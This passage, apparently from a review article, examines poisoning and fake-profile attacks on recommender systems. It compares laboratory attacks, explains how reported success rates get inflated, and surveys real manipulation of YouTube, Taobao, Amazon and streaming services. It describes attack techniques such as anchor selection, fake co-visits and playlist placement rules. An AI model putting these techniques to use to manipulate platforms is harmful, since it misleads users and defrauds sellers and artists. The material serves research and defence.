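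Li, Di and Chen divided the users of MovieLens 100K into thirds by how much the recommender predicted they would like a randomly chosen target item. They then ran the attack by Tang and colleagues with an attack size of 1 percent. The least receptive third had the greatest influence on the fake profiles, but the hit ratio hardly rose outside the most receptive third.

The paper's own attack, DADA, uses the loss differently. It ignores users who already have the target on their list. For everyone else, it maximises −log(1 − b × s), where s is the target's predicted score and b is a constant. The slope is b/(1 − b × s), which grows with s, so the attack gives more weight to users who are more receptive to the target. If b × s is 0.8 for one user and 0.1 for another, a small increase in the first user's score raises the objective 4.5 times as much as the same increase in the second's.

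DADA is also designed to spread the attack over users with different tastes. When Li, Di and Chen grouped users into three communities, the fake profiles made by the older attack clustered in one of them, and the target's hit ratio rose substantially only there. DADA gives extra weight to users whose predictions the attack has so far changed least. Adding this rule to the older attack raised the hit ratio in all three communities.

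The researchers then compared DADA with ten other attacks at an attack size of 1 percent. As on Gowalla, they counted five random targets together, but the table uses a list of ten. All figures are percentages of real users, averaged over five runs.

| Data | Attack | Weighted matrix factorization | Neural collaborative filtering | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | None | 9.01 | 10.94 | 9.77 |
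| | Random fillers | 9.07 | 11.34 | 9.87 |
| | Fang and colleagues, 2018 | 9.06 | 11.72 | 9.91 |
| | Tang and colleagues, 2020 | 10.17 | 12.29 | 10.08 |
| | DADA | 12.20 | 15.13 | 10.40 |
| MovieLens 1M | None | 1.95 | 1.58 | 2.57 |
| | Random fillers | 1.96 | 1.74 | 2.64 |
| | Fang and colleagues, 2018 | 2.02 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| | Tang and colleagues, 2020 | 2.27 | 2.24 | 3.18 |
| | DADA | 2.86 | 2.33 | 3.62 |

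These results suggest that earlier papers understated what an attacker with the same accounts could do. Against weighted matrix factorization on MovieLens 100K, DADA achieved a gain of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the attack by Tang and colleagues. But the absolute effect on the larger dataset was still small. Sixty fake accounts put one of five films in the top ten of 45 to 63 additional people, depending on the model, or about one person per fake account.

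### Other choices that move the figure

Researchers make several further choices that affect the success rate they report. Some raise the hit ratio after the attack but reduce the gain as a multiple of the hit ratio without an attack, so the same attack can look stronger or weaker depending on which figure the abstract gives.

| Choice | Hit ratio after the attack | Gain as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
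| Sparse dataset | Usually raises | Usually raises |
| Longer recommendation list | Raises | Usually lowers |
| Several targets counted as one | Raises | Little change if the ratios are small |
| Obscure targets | Usually lowers | Raises |
| Only receptive users counted | Raises | Varies |
| Sparse users and items dropped | Either | Either |
| Target ranked against a sample of items | Raises | Usually lowers |
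| No detector | Raises | Usually raises |
| Few repeated runs | Either | Either |
| Imprecise optimisation | Lowers | Lowers |

*Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that its attack reached 55.3 percent of users on a dataset of musical products, at an attack size of 3 percent. Profiles with random fillers reached 26.5 percent, which is still far higher than the best result Fang and colleagues got with optimised profiles on MovieLens 100K, even with their largest budget. Differences in hit ratios between papers may therefore be due more to the data than to the attacks.

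Fang and colleagues measured the same attack with recommendation lists of different lengths. On MovieLens 100K, at an attack size of 3 percent, random target items appeared in the top five for 0.66 percent of users, compared with 0.01 percent without an attack. They appeared in the top 20 for 2.43 percent of users, compared with 0.85 percent without an attack. The longer list nearly quadrupled the hit ratio under attack, but that ratio was only about three times the rate without an attack, compared with 66 times for the shorter list.

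When recommendation lists are very long, the share of users who are recommended a target after an attack means almost nothing unless it is compared with the share before the attack. Li, Di and Chen used a list of 100 films on MovieLens 100K. Without an attack, LightGCN recommended at least one of the five targets to 79.4 percent of users, and the DADA attack raised this to 81.3 percent. A list of 100 covers about 6 percent of that catalogue, and few people would look through the whole list.

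An attack's reported success depends on which users are counted. *Adversarial Recommendation* (2018) describes an attack meant to lower an item's predicted scores. Across all users who had not rated the item, the predicted score fell by an average of 0.48. It fell by 8 among the five users with the highest predictions before the attack, and rose by almost 6 among the five with the lowest. A promotion attack would look similarly powerful if its hit ratio were computed only for the most receptive users.

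Choosing a narrow audience can still be reasonable if that is the audience the attacker wants to reach. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) estimates how much each additional fake account would raise the chance of reaching each user in a chosen group, then divides the budget to get the largest total increase. The resulting hit ratio describes that group and can't be applied to everyone on the site.

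Some studies filter out sparse data. *Poisoning Decentralized Collaborative Recommender System and Its Countermeasures* (2024) drops users and items with fewer than five interactions, and Tang and colleagues required at least 15. Filtering has opposing effects on reported success. One is to raise the hit ratio, because a smaller catalogue leaves the target with fewer rivals. Li, Di and Chen found that extra fake accounts helped more on MovieLens 100K, with 1,682 films, than on MovieLens 1M, with 3,706, and they attribute the difference to catalogue size. In the Last.fm data of Huang and colleagues, filtering removed about nine in ten artists, so a given artist became 11 times as likely to appear in a random list of ten.

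Filtering also makes the rating matrix denser, which weakens the attack because each target has more real interactions to offset the fake ones. It excludes many of the products a new seller would want to promote, too. Fang and colleagues defined an unpopular item as one with at most five ratings, and a filter requiring at least five would remove nearly all of these. Measuring the net effect would require running the same attack with and without the filter, using the same number of fake accounts.

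To save time, some recommender research ranks an item against a random sample of the catalogue, which can inflate an attack's success rate. If 500 items in a catalogue of 10,000 rank above the target, it will not appear in a real top ten. But in a random sample of 100 items, only about five would rank above it on average, and it would make the top ten about 97 percent of the time. Krichene and Rendle showed in 2020 that sampling can also reverse which of two recommenders scores higher. Fang and colleagues and Li, Di and Chen define their lists over all the items a user has not yet interacted with, so this objection does not apply to their figures.

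The attack that Fang and colleagues tested in 2018 was less effective when a classifier, trained on 150 fake and 150 real profiles, filtered out suspected fakes. On the video data, at an attack size of 1 percent, the classifier missed 22 percent of the optimised profiles, and the hit ratio for random targets fell from 6.25 to 1.97 percent. At 5 percent, it missed half of the fakes, and the hit ratio fell from 29.7 to 17.9 percent. They did not report results with the classifier for unpopular targets, so it is unclear how much of the 580-fold gain for those targets would remain.

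This detector was trained on profiles made by the same attack, which a platform might not have. It also flagged about 7 percent of genuine users. But real platforms can use evidence not found in a rating matrix, such as accounts' IP addresses. In tests by Mao and colleagues, attacks with small budgets produced hit ratios of around 1 percent or less on sparse data. They state that their tests measure the effect of poisoned data and leave out a platform's full protections against abuse.

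Tang and colleagues averaged four runs and Li, Di and Chen averaged five, which may be too few on small datasets to distinguish a weak attack from luck. For LightGCN on MovieLens 100K, the 2020 attack by Fang and colleagues was meant to raise the targets' hit ratio but appeared to lower it by 0.53 percentage points, or five people. DADA's gain on the same model was 0.63 points, or six people. The 2020 attack may really have backfired, but random variation is at least as plausible, and if that is the cause, a gain of about the same size proves little. Chance can move any one result up or down, so it inflates the literature only if researchers are more likely to publish the lucky results.

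### Attempts to repeat the results

No independent replication of the main fake-profile attacks appears to have been published between 2024 and 2026. The closest substitute is a comparison by Li, Di and Chen, who ran eight of the older optimised or neural attacks on the same data with the same budget.

In that comparison, the 2018 attack by Fang and colleagues performed almost the same as random fillers on MovieLens 100K, although it had tripled the hit ratio in its original test. This isn't a failed replication, because Li, Di and Chen attacked different models, counted five targets together and let each fake account rate up to about 84 films, whereas the original allowed ten fillers. The result agrees with the original paper's test on matrix factorization, where optimisation brought no advantage at the same attack size.

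The attack by Tang and colleagues fared better, outperforming the four attacks that Fang and colleagues and Li and colleagues had published between 2016 and 2020 on all three models and both MovieLens datasets. This supports the claim that a more exact gradient matters, and the researchers who ran the comparison had no stake in that attack. However, they were also proposing their own attack, DADA. Anyone who proposes a new attack has more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals, so the results reported for a new attack are less trustworthy than the differences between older ones.

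Researchers in the field have complained about these comparisons. Wang (2023), in *RecAD*, blamed the lack of an accepted benchmark for "unfair performance comparison and limited credibility of experiments", and introduced a library with shared datasets, code, settings and attack budgets. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, released another library, ARLib. Shared code makes it easier to repeat an experiment and to give every attack the same budget, but that budget can still be unrealistic.

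Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues reviewed more than 30 attacks and more than 40 countermeasures in *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (2024). They wrote that nobody had systematically linked defences to the properties of the attacks, which made it difficult or even impossible to assess the risks and the likely success of a defence. They organised the published findings and supplied some of the missing links, but a survey can't establish whether other researchers could reproduce the results.

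Replications of ordinary recommender research give some reason for concern. *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025) examined recommenders that pass information along a graph, the family that includes LightGCN. It found faulty splits between training and test data, published code that did not match the papers' descriptions, and a tendency to compare against new or complex methods that performed worse than simpler ones. It could not confirm the claims of most of the papers it covered. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent Aware Recommendation Models*, tried to reproduce five models that infer a user's current intent. Two did not give the published results, and each of the five performed worse than at least one traditional method.

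These problems affect attack research to different degrees. Leaks between training and test data matter less there, because a target item's hit ratio is calculated from the recommendation lists alone, without held-out ratings. Mismatched code and badly tuned baselines could distort an attack paper as much as any other. A badly tuned recommender could also be unusually easy to poison, as the matrix factorization result on sparse video data suggests.

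### What a paper should report

A reader could judge what a success rate means for another system if the paper gave:

- the hit ratio with and without the attack, as a percentage and as a number of people, beside any multiple;
- the number of fake accounts, the interactions in each, and the number of real interactions the target had before the attack;
- the length of the list, the size of the catalogue before and after filtering, and whether the target competed with all of it;
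- how many targets count towards one hit, how the researchers chose them, and which real users they evaluated;
- the result for random fillers with the same budget;
- the result on at least one victim of a different kind from the surrogate, together with evidence that this victim makes sensible recommendations when nobody attacks it;
- the result with a detector that has not seen the attack, and the share of genuine users it removes;
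- the spread over repeated runs and over individual targets, including runs without an attack.

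## What manipulators of real platforms do

Platforms, economists and prosecutors have described manipulators who used simple rules and many accounts, and judged success by ratings, sales or payments. There is no sign that any of them used a surrogate model to design fake profiles. Researchers who attacked live services used methods closer to the optimised attacks in this literature, but they worked from public recommendation lists, without a rating matrix. The known cases may be unrepresentative because the most careful manipulators are the hardest to catch.

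### Two experiments on live services

Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, tested an attack on YouTube, Google's search engine and Amazon. The attack changed the history of one real user at a time and needed no fake profiles. When a user visited a web page the attacker controlled, the page made the user's browser send false activity to a service that kept the user's history. The service then adjusted its recommendations to the false history.

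On YouTube, the researchers first promoted 100 existing channels to new accounts with no viewing history. The promoted videos appeared among the suggestions beside all 114 test videos. The researchers then promoted one modest channel, with about 2,000 views per video, to 22 volunteers with long histories. Fourteen of the volunteers saw at least one of its videos among the suggestions in each of three viewings. Long histories seemed to offer some protection, although the promotion worked almost 80 percent of the time on one account with almost 3,500 earlier viewings.

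The effect on Google was mostly short-lived. False searches moved 28 percent of the chosen websites from the second or third page of results to the first if the user searched for the promoted term immediately afterwards. When the user made 20 unrelated searches in between, fewer than 1 percent of attempts succeeded.

One part of the study resembles data poisoning more closely. Xing and colleagues uploaded two short videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. Fewer than 70 views of each were enough for YouTube to treat the videos as related. When the researchers added the first video to a new account's history, the second was the top suggestion beside 80 of the 114 test videos. Neither video had an audience of its own, so the volunteers' views did not have to outweigh genuine ones.

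Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked the lists that sites show under headings such as "People who viewed this also viewed". Sites can build these lists with a score much like the cosine similarity described earlier, but calculated from items opened in the same session instead of purchases. The researchers wrote a program that repeatedly opened a target item together with other items, the anchors, until the target appeared on the anchors' lists.

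The researchers did optimise this attack. They calculated which anchors to use and how many fake visits to give each one, so that a limited number of visits would put the target in front of the largest audience. For this they used the public recommendation lists and the popularity of each item, which YouTube displayed and which they estimated on other sites. They did not need any individual user's history.

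After a week of preparation, the attack ran from a single computer for three weeks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site, the researchers tried to promote 20 items and demote 20 others. Every 12 hours, the program checked the results and replaced anchors that had repeatedly failed. On YouTube, each promoted video reached the lists of more than 200 other videos on average. On Yelp, where a list has only three places, a promoted restaurant reached the lists of more than 20 others. On LinkedIn, a promoted person gained about 15 appearances.

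The anchors for each promoted YouTube video had more than 600,000 views in total, but most of those views presumably came before the attack. Yang, Gong and Cai did not measure how many people later saw the promoted videos or clicked on them.

Few of these attacks required many accounts. The researchers opened ten on eBay, which gave much more weight to registered users, and used five real ones on LinkedIn. Amazon's lists were harder to attack because once a product had sold about five times within a certain period, Amazon replaced the list based on views with one based on purchases. The researchers considered fake purchases too expensive.

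Both experiments tested services that have since changed. Google had moved YouTube to neural networks by 2016. Since 2020, the Chrome browser has by default withheld most login data from requests that one site triggers on another, which blocks much of what Xing and colleagues did. The experiments show that outsiders have changed the recommendations of large commercial sites without seeing the rating matrix, though the same attacks may not work today.

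Researchers who design laboratory attacks cite the two studies as evidence that fake-profile attacks have worked on real platforms. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), for example, write in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* that researchers have "successfully performed shilling attacks against real-world RS" (recommender systems). But neither study added designed fake profiles to a rating matrix, and Yang, Gong and Cai state that such attacks don't apply to the kind of recommender they tested. Lin and colleagues' own attack builds fake profiles by altering copies of real users' ratings, so it requires individual rating histories, which the live attacks did not use.

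### Fake clicks on Taobao

Sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, have used a similar method for profit. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, call it "Ride Item's Coattails". Fake clicks link a low-quality product with popular ones, so the site recommends it to people interested in those.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), a team that included Alibaba staff, report in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* that a common kind of fraud on Taobao uses groups of paid workers, often with many accounts, who click on popular products and the target product within a short time. A seller can choose the popular products just by browsing the site. How many accounts a typical campaign uses and how much it raises sales remain unclear.

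Always choosing the most popular products is probably wasteful. In simulations by Yang, Gong and Cai, an attack that did so reached a smaller audience than one that calculated which products to use, because a popular product already has strong links to many others. Sellers may prefer popular products because they are easy to find, or because clicks cost so little that the waste doesn't matter.

The Taobao data suggest that much of the known fraud is crude, since a rule that looks only at numbers of clicks can find most of it. The data cover 996,090 users, 381,611 products and about 3.1 million links, each joining a user to a product they clicked. Experts labelled 0.62 percent of the links, or about 19,000, as fraudulent and 3.53 percent as legitimate. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that discards users who clicked on too few products and products that attracted too few users, repeats this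 until nothing more drops out, and flags every remaining link. With the best thresholds, the rule found 78 percent of the labelled fraud, and 84 percent of the labelled links it flagged were fraudulent (its precision). The team's own model, which also used information about users and products, found 98 percent with a precision of 93 percent.

The same paper covers a second kind of fraud, in which groups of fake accounts also rate ordinary products to look like real customers. These accounts are closer to the fake profiles in the poisoning literature, but the researchers had no observed attack of this kind to study and simulated one on data about trust between Bitcoin traders.

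### Paid reviewers and automated listeners

The best evidence on Amazon comes from *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), for which the economists He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio monitored private Facebook groups in 2019 and 2020. They identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers. Typically, the reviewer buys the product on Amazon, posts a five-star review and receives a refund from the seller.

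The products' ratings and numbers of reviews rose briefly. Using a temporary change in Amazon's policy, the economists estimated that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, on average more than 100 days after they appeared. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products.

Unlike the fake accounts in most experiments, these reviewers are real customers with real purchase histories. The seller neither chooses nor pays for their filler items. Regular shoppers already meet Amazon's $50 spending rule, so it costs the seller nothing. Amazon also can't easily ignore the purchase as fake, because somebody did order and receive the product. The study measured ratings and sales but didn't test whether Amazon's recommender suggested the products to more people.

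Streaming fraud involves automated accounts on a larger scale. In September 2024, US federal prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having programs play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. The indictment covers about seven years. It quotes a plan from October 2017 for 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, that comes to

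1,040 × 636 × $0.005 ≈ $3,300 a day,

or about $1.2 million a year. If the allegations are right, one person with a few associates can run a thousand accounts for years, which is more than most poisoning experiments on small datasets require.

Smith spread the plays over thousands of songs, allegedly so that no single song would attract attention, whereas an attacker who wants a recommender to favour one song has to concentrate plays on it. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in June 2025 that fully AI-generated music made up only about 0.5 percent of its streams, and that up to 70 percent of those streams were fraudulent. It attributed the fraud to people seeking royalties, and it excludes fully AI-generated music from its algorithmic recommendations. Such fraud can still distort a recommender's training data as a side effect.

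### Fans who reorder their playlists

Real users can also coordinate without payment. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated a campaign to test whether fans could promote a little-known artist by adding a song to their existing playlists. They used a transformer model that Deezer had deployed to all its users, and trained it on a public set of a million Spotify playlists.

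Each fan in the simulation adds the same new song to one playlist and changes nothing else. The model learns which songs tend to follow which, so the song's position determines the playlists for which the model will later suggest it. The researchers tried two rules for choosing the position:

- **Before a common song.** The fans pool their playlists, find the song that occurs most often in them, and put the new song directly before it. They repeat this with the remaining playlists. Many fans thus teach the model to suggest the new song in similar situations.
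- **After a rare song.** Each fan puts the new song directly after the least popular song in the playlist. Nearly half of the tracks in the Spotify data occur only once, so a single playlist may supply all the evidence about what follows a particular track.

To follow the first rule, fans need only their own playlists. For the second, they need a rough idea of each song's popularity across the platform, which they could estimate from public play counts. Neither rule requires knowing the model's parameters or design.

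Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure success relative to effort. If the fans control a share α of the playlists, and S(α) is the share of test playlists for which the model then recommends the song, the amplification is

(S(α) − S(0)) / α

S(0) is zero here because the song is new. The simulated groups controlled between 0.001 and 2 percent of the training data. With as few as 60 playlists, the amplification reached 25, about 40 times that of an average song that appears equally often. Putting the song at the same position in every playlist had very little effect.

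The gain is small in absolute terms, though it could still matter to an unknown musician. Sixty playlists out of a million is 0.006 percent, and 25 times that is 0.15 percent, or about 1,500 recommendations per million playlists. The simulation also drew its fans at random from all users. A real artist's fans probably share tastes, so their playlists might influence a narrower range of recommendations.

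Like poisoners, these fans coordinate their data to change what a model learns. But their accounts belong to real people, and the playlists reflect what they like, apart from one song. Phone checks, spending rules and purges of fake accounts would therefore have no effect on them. The damage to other listeners also appears limited. Even when the fans controlled more than 3 percent of playlists, the new song displaced a relevant one in fewer than 15 percent of the cases where the model recommended the new song. A platform might reasonably allow such a campaign, but it would be unlikely to allow a seller to invent 60 customers.

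### Simple rules and direct feedback

The table sets these cases beside each other. Only the first two and the last come from researchers' own experiments.

| Case | What they knew | Accounts | Period | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, YouTube | Roughly how YouTube used viewing histories | 22 volunteers' own accounts | Tested straight after the attack | 14 of 22 saw a promoted video in every viewing |
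| Yang, Gong and Cai, YouTube | Public lists, view counts and the general formula | One computer | Three weeks, after one of preparation | Each target on more than 200 lists |
| Taobao sellers | Which products are popular | Groups with many accounts, number unknown | Short bursts | Unknown |
| Amazon sellers | Their own ratings and sales | Recruited customers | Recruitment observed in 2019 and 2020 | Brief rise in ratings, large effect on sales |
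| Streaming case | The payment per play | 1,040 planned in 2017 | About seven years | Over $10 million in royalties, according to prosecutors |
| Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, simulated fans | Song counts | 60 playlists | One training run | Song recommended for about 0.15% of playlists |

The manipulators who acted for money seem to have focused on recruiting people, running accounts and controlling costs. The streaming plan contains a careful calculation of revenue per account but no model of a recommender. This fits the general claim by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers use simple tactics.

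Manipulators on a live platform also don't need a surrogate, because they can see results directly. An Amazon seller can check the product's rating and sales every day, and a streaming fraudster receives royalty statements. Yang, Gong and Cai observed a delay of one to two days between their fake visits and the changes in the lists, so an attacker could drop an unsuccessful anchor within the same week. These manipulators had many attempts but little data, unlike the attacker in the standard poisoning experiment, who gets complete data and a single attempt.

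Optimisation could still help manipulators. In the playlist simulation, a simple rule achieved far more than careless placement, and anyone could copy such a rule from a published paper. Fraudsters may have had little reason to try harder, because sheer volume is enough to raise ratings and royalties. But a seller who mainly wanted to appear in other customers' recommendations would gain more from choosing carefully what else the fake accounts interact with.

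### The cases nobody has detected

Platforms can underestimate how common sophisticated manipulation is because they only know about the campaigns they detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 campaigns target a shop, of which 90 use crude profiles and ten use optimised ones. If the shop detects 80 percent of the crude campaigns and 10 percent of the optimised ones, it will find 72 crude campaigns and one optimised one. Optimised campaigns will then make up about 1 percent of those it detects, but 10 percent of all campaigns and a third of the 27 it missed.

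About 96 percent of the links in the Taobao data carry no label, so Yu and colleagues could measure accuracy only on the rest. Their model's 98 percent is therefore a share of the fraud that experts had already recognised. The researchers also assumed that a link was legitimate, and labelled it that way, if its user or product had no other links.

The Amazon evidence is less exposed to the problem because He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found products through sellers' recruitment of reviewers, without relying on Amazon to identify them. But they could only find sellers who advertised for reviewers, so a seller with a private list of helpers would not appear in the sample. The streaming case became public because prosecutors brought charges, and prosecutors are more likely to pursue a fraud that has earned millions than one that has earned a few thousand dollars.

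Where ratings are public, as in Community Notes, outsiders can search for coordination that the platform has missed. Elsewhere, only the platform can search. It could ask experts to examine a random sample of unlabelled clicks, which would show how common recognisable fraud is but miss convincing fakes. It could also stage its own attacks and count how many its detectors catch, although Yu and colleagues judged this too expensive as a way of labelling data. In the invented example, staged attacks would reveal that the detectors catch 80 percent of crude campaigns and 10 percent of optimised ones. Dividing the detected campaigns by these rates gives 72 / 0.8 = 90 crude campaigns and 1 / 0.1 = 10 optimised ones, though the second estimate would be very uncertain because it rests on a single detected campaign.
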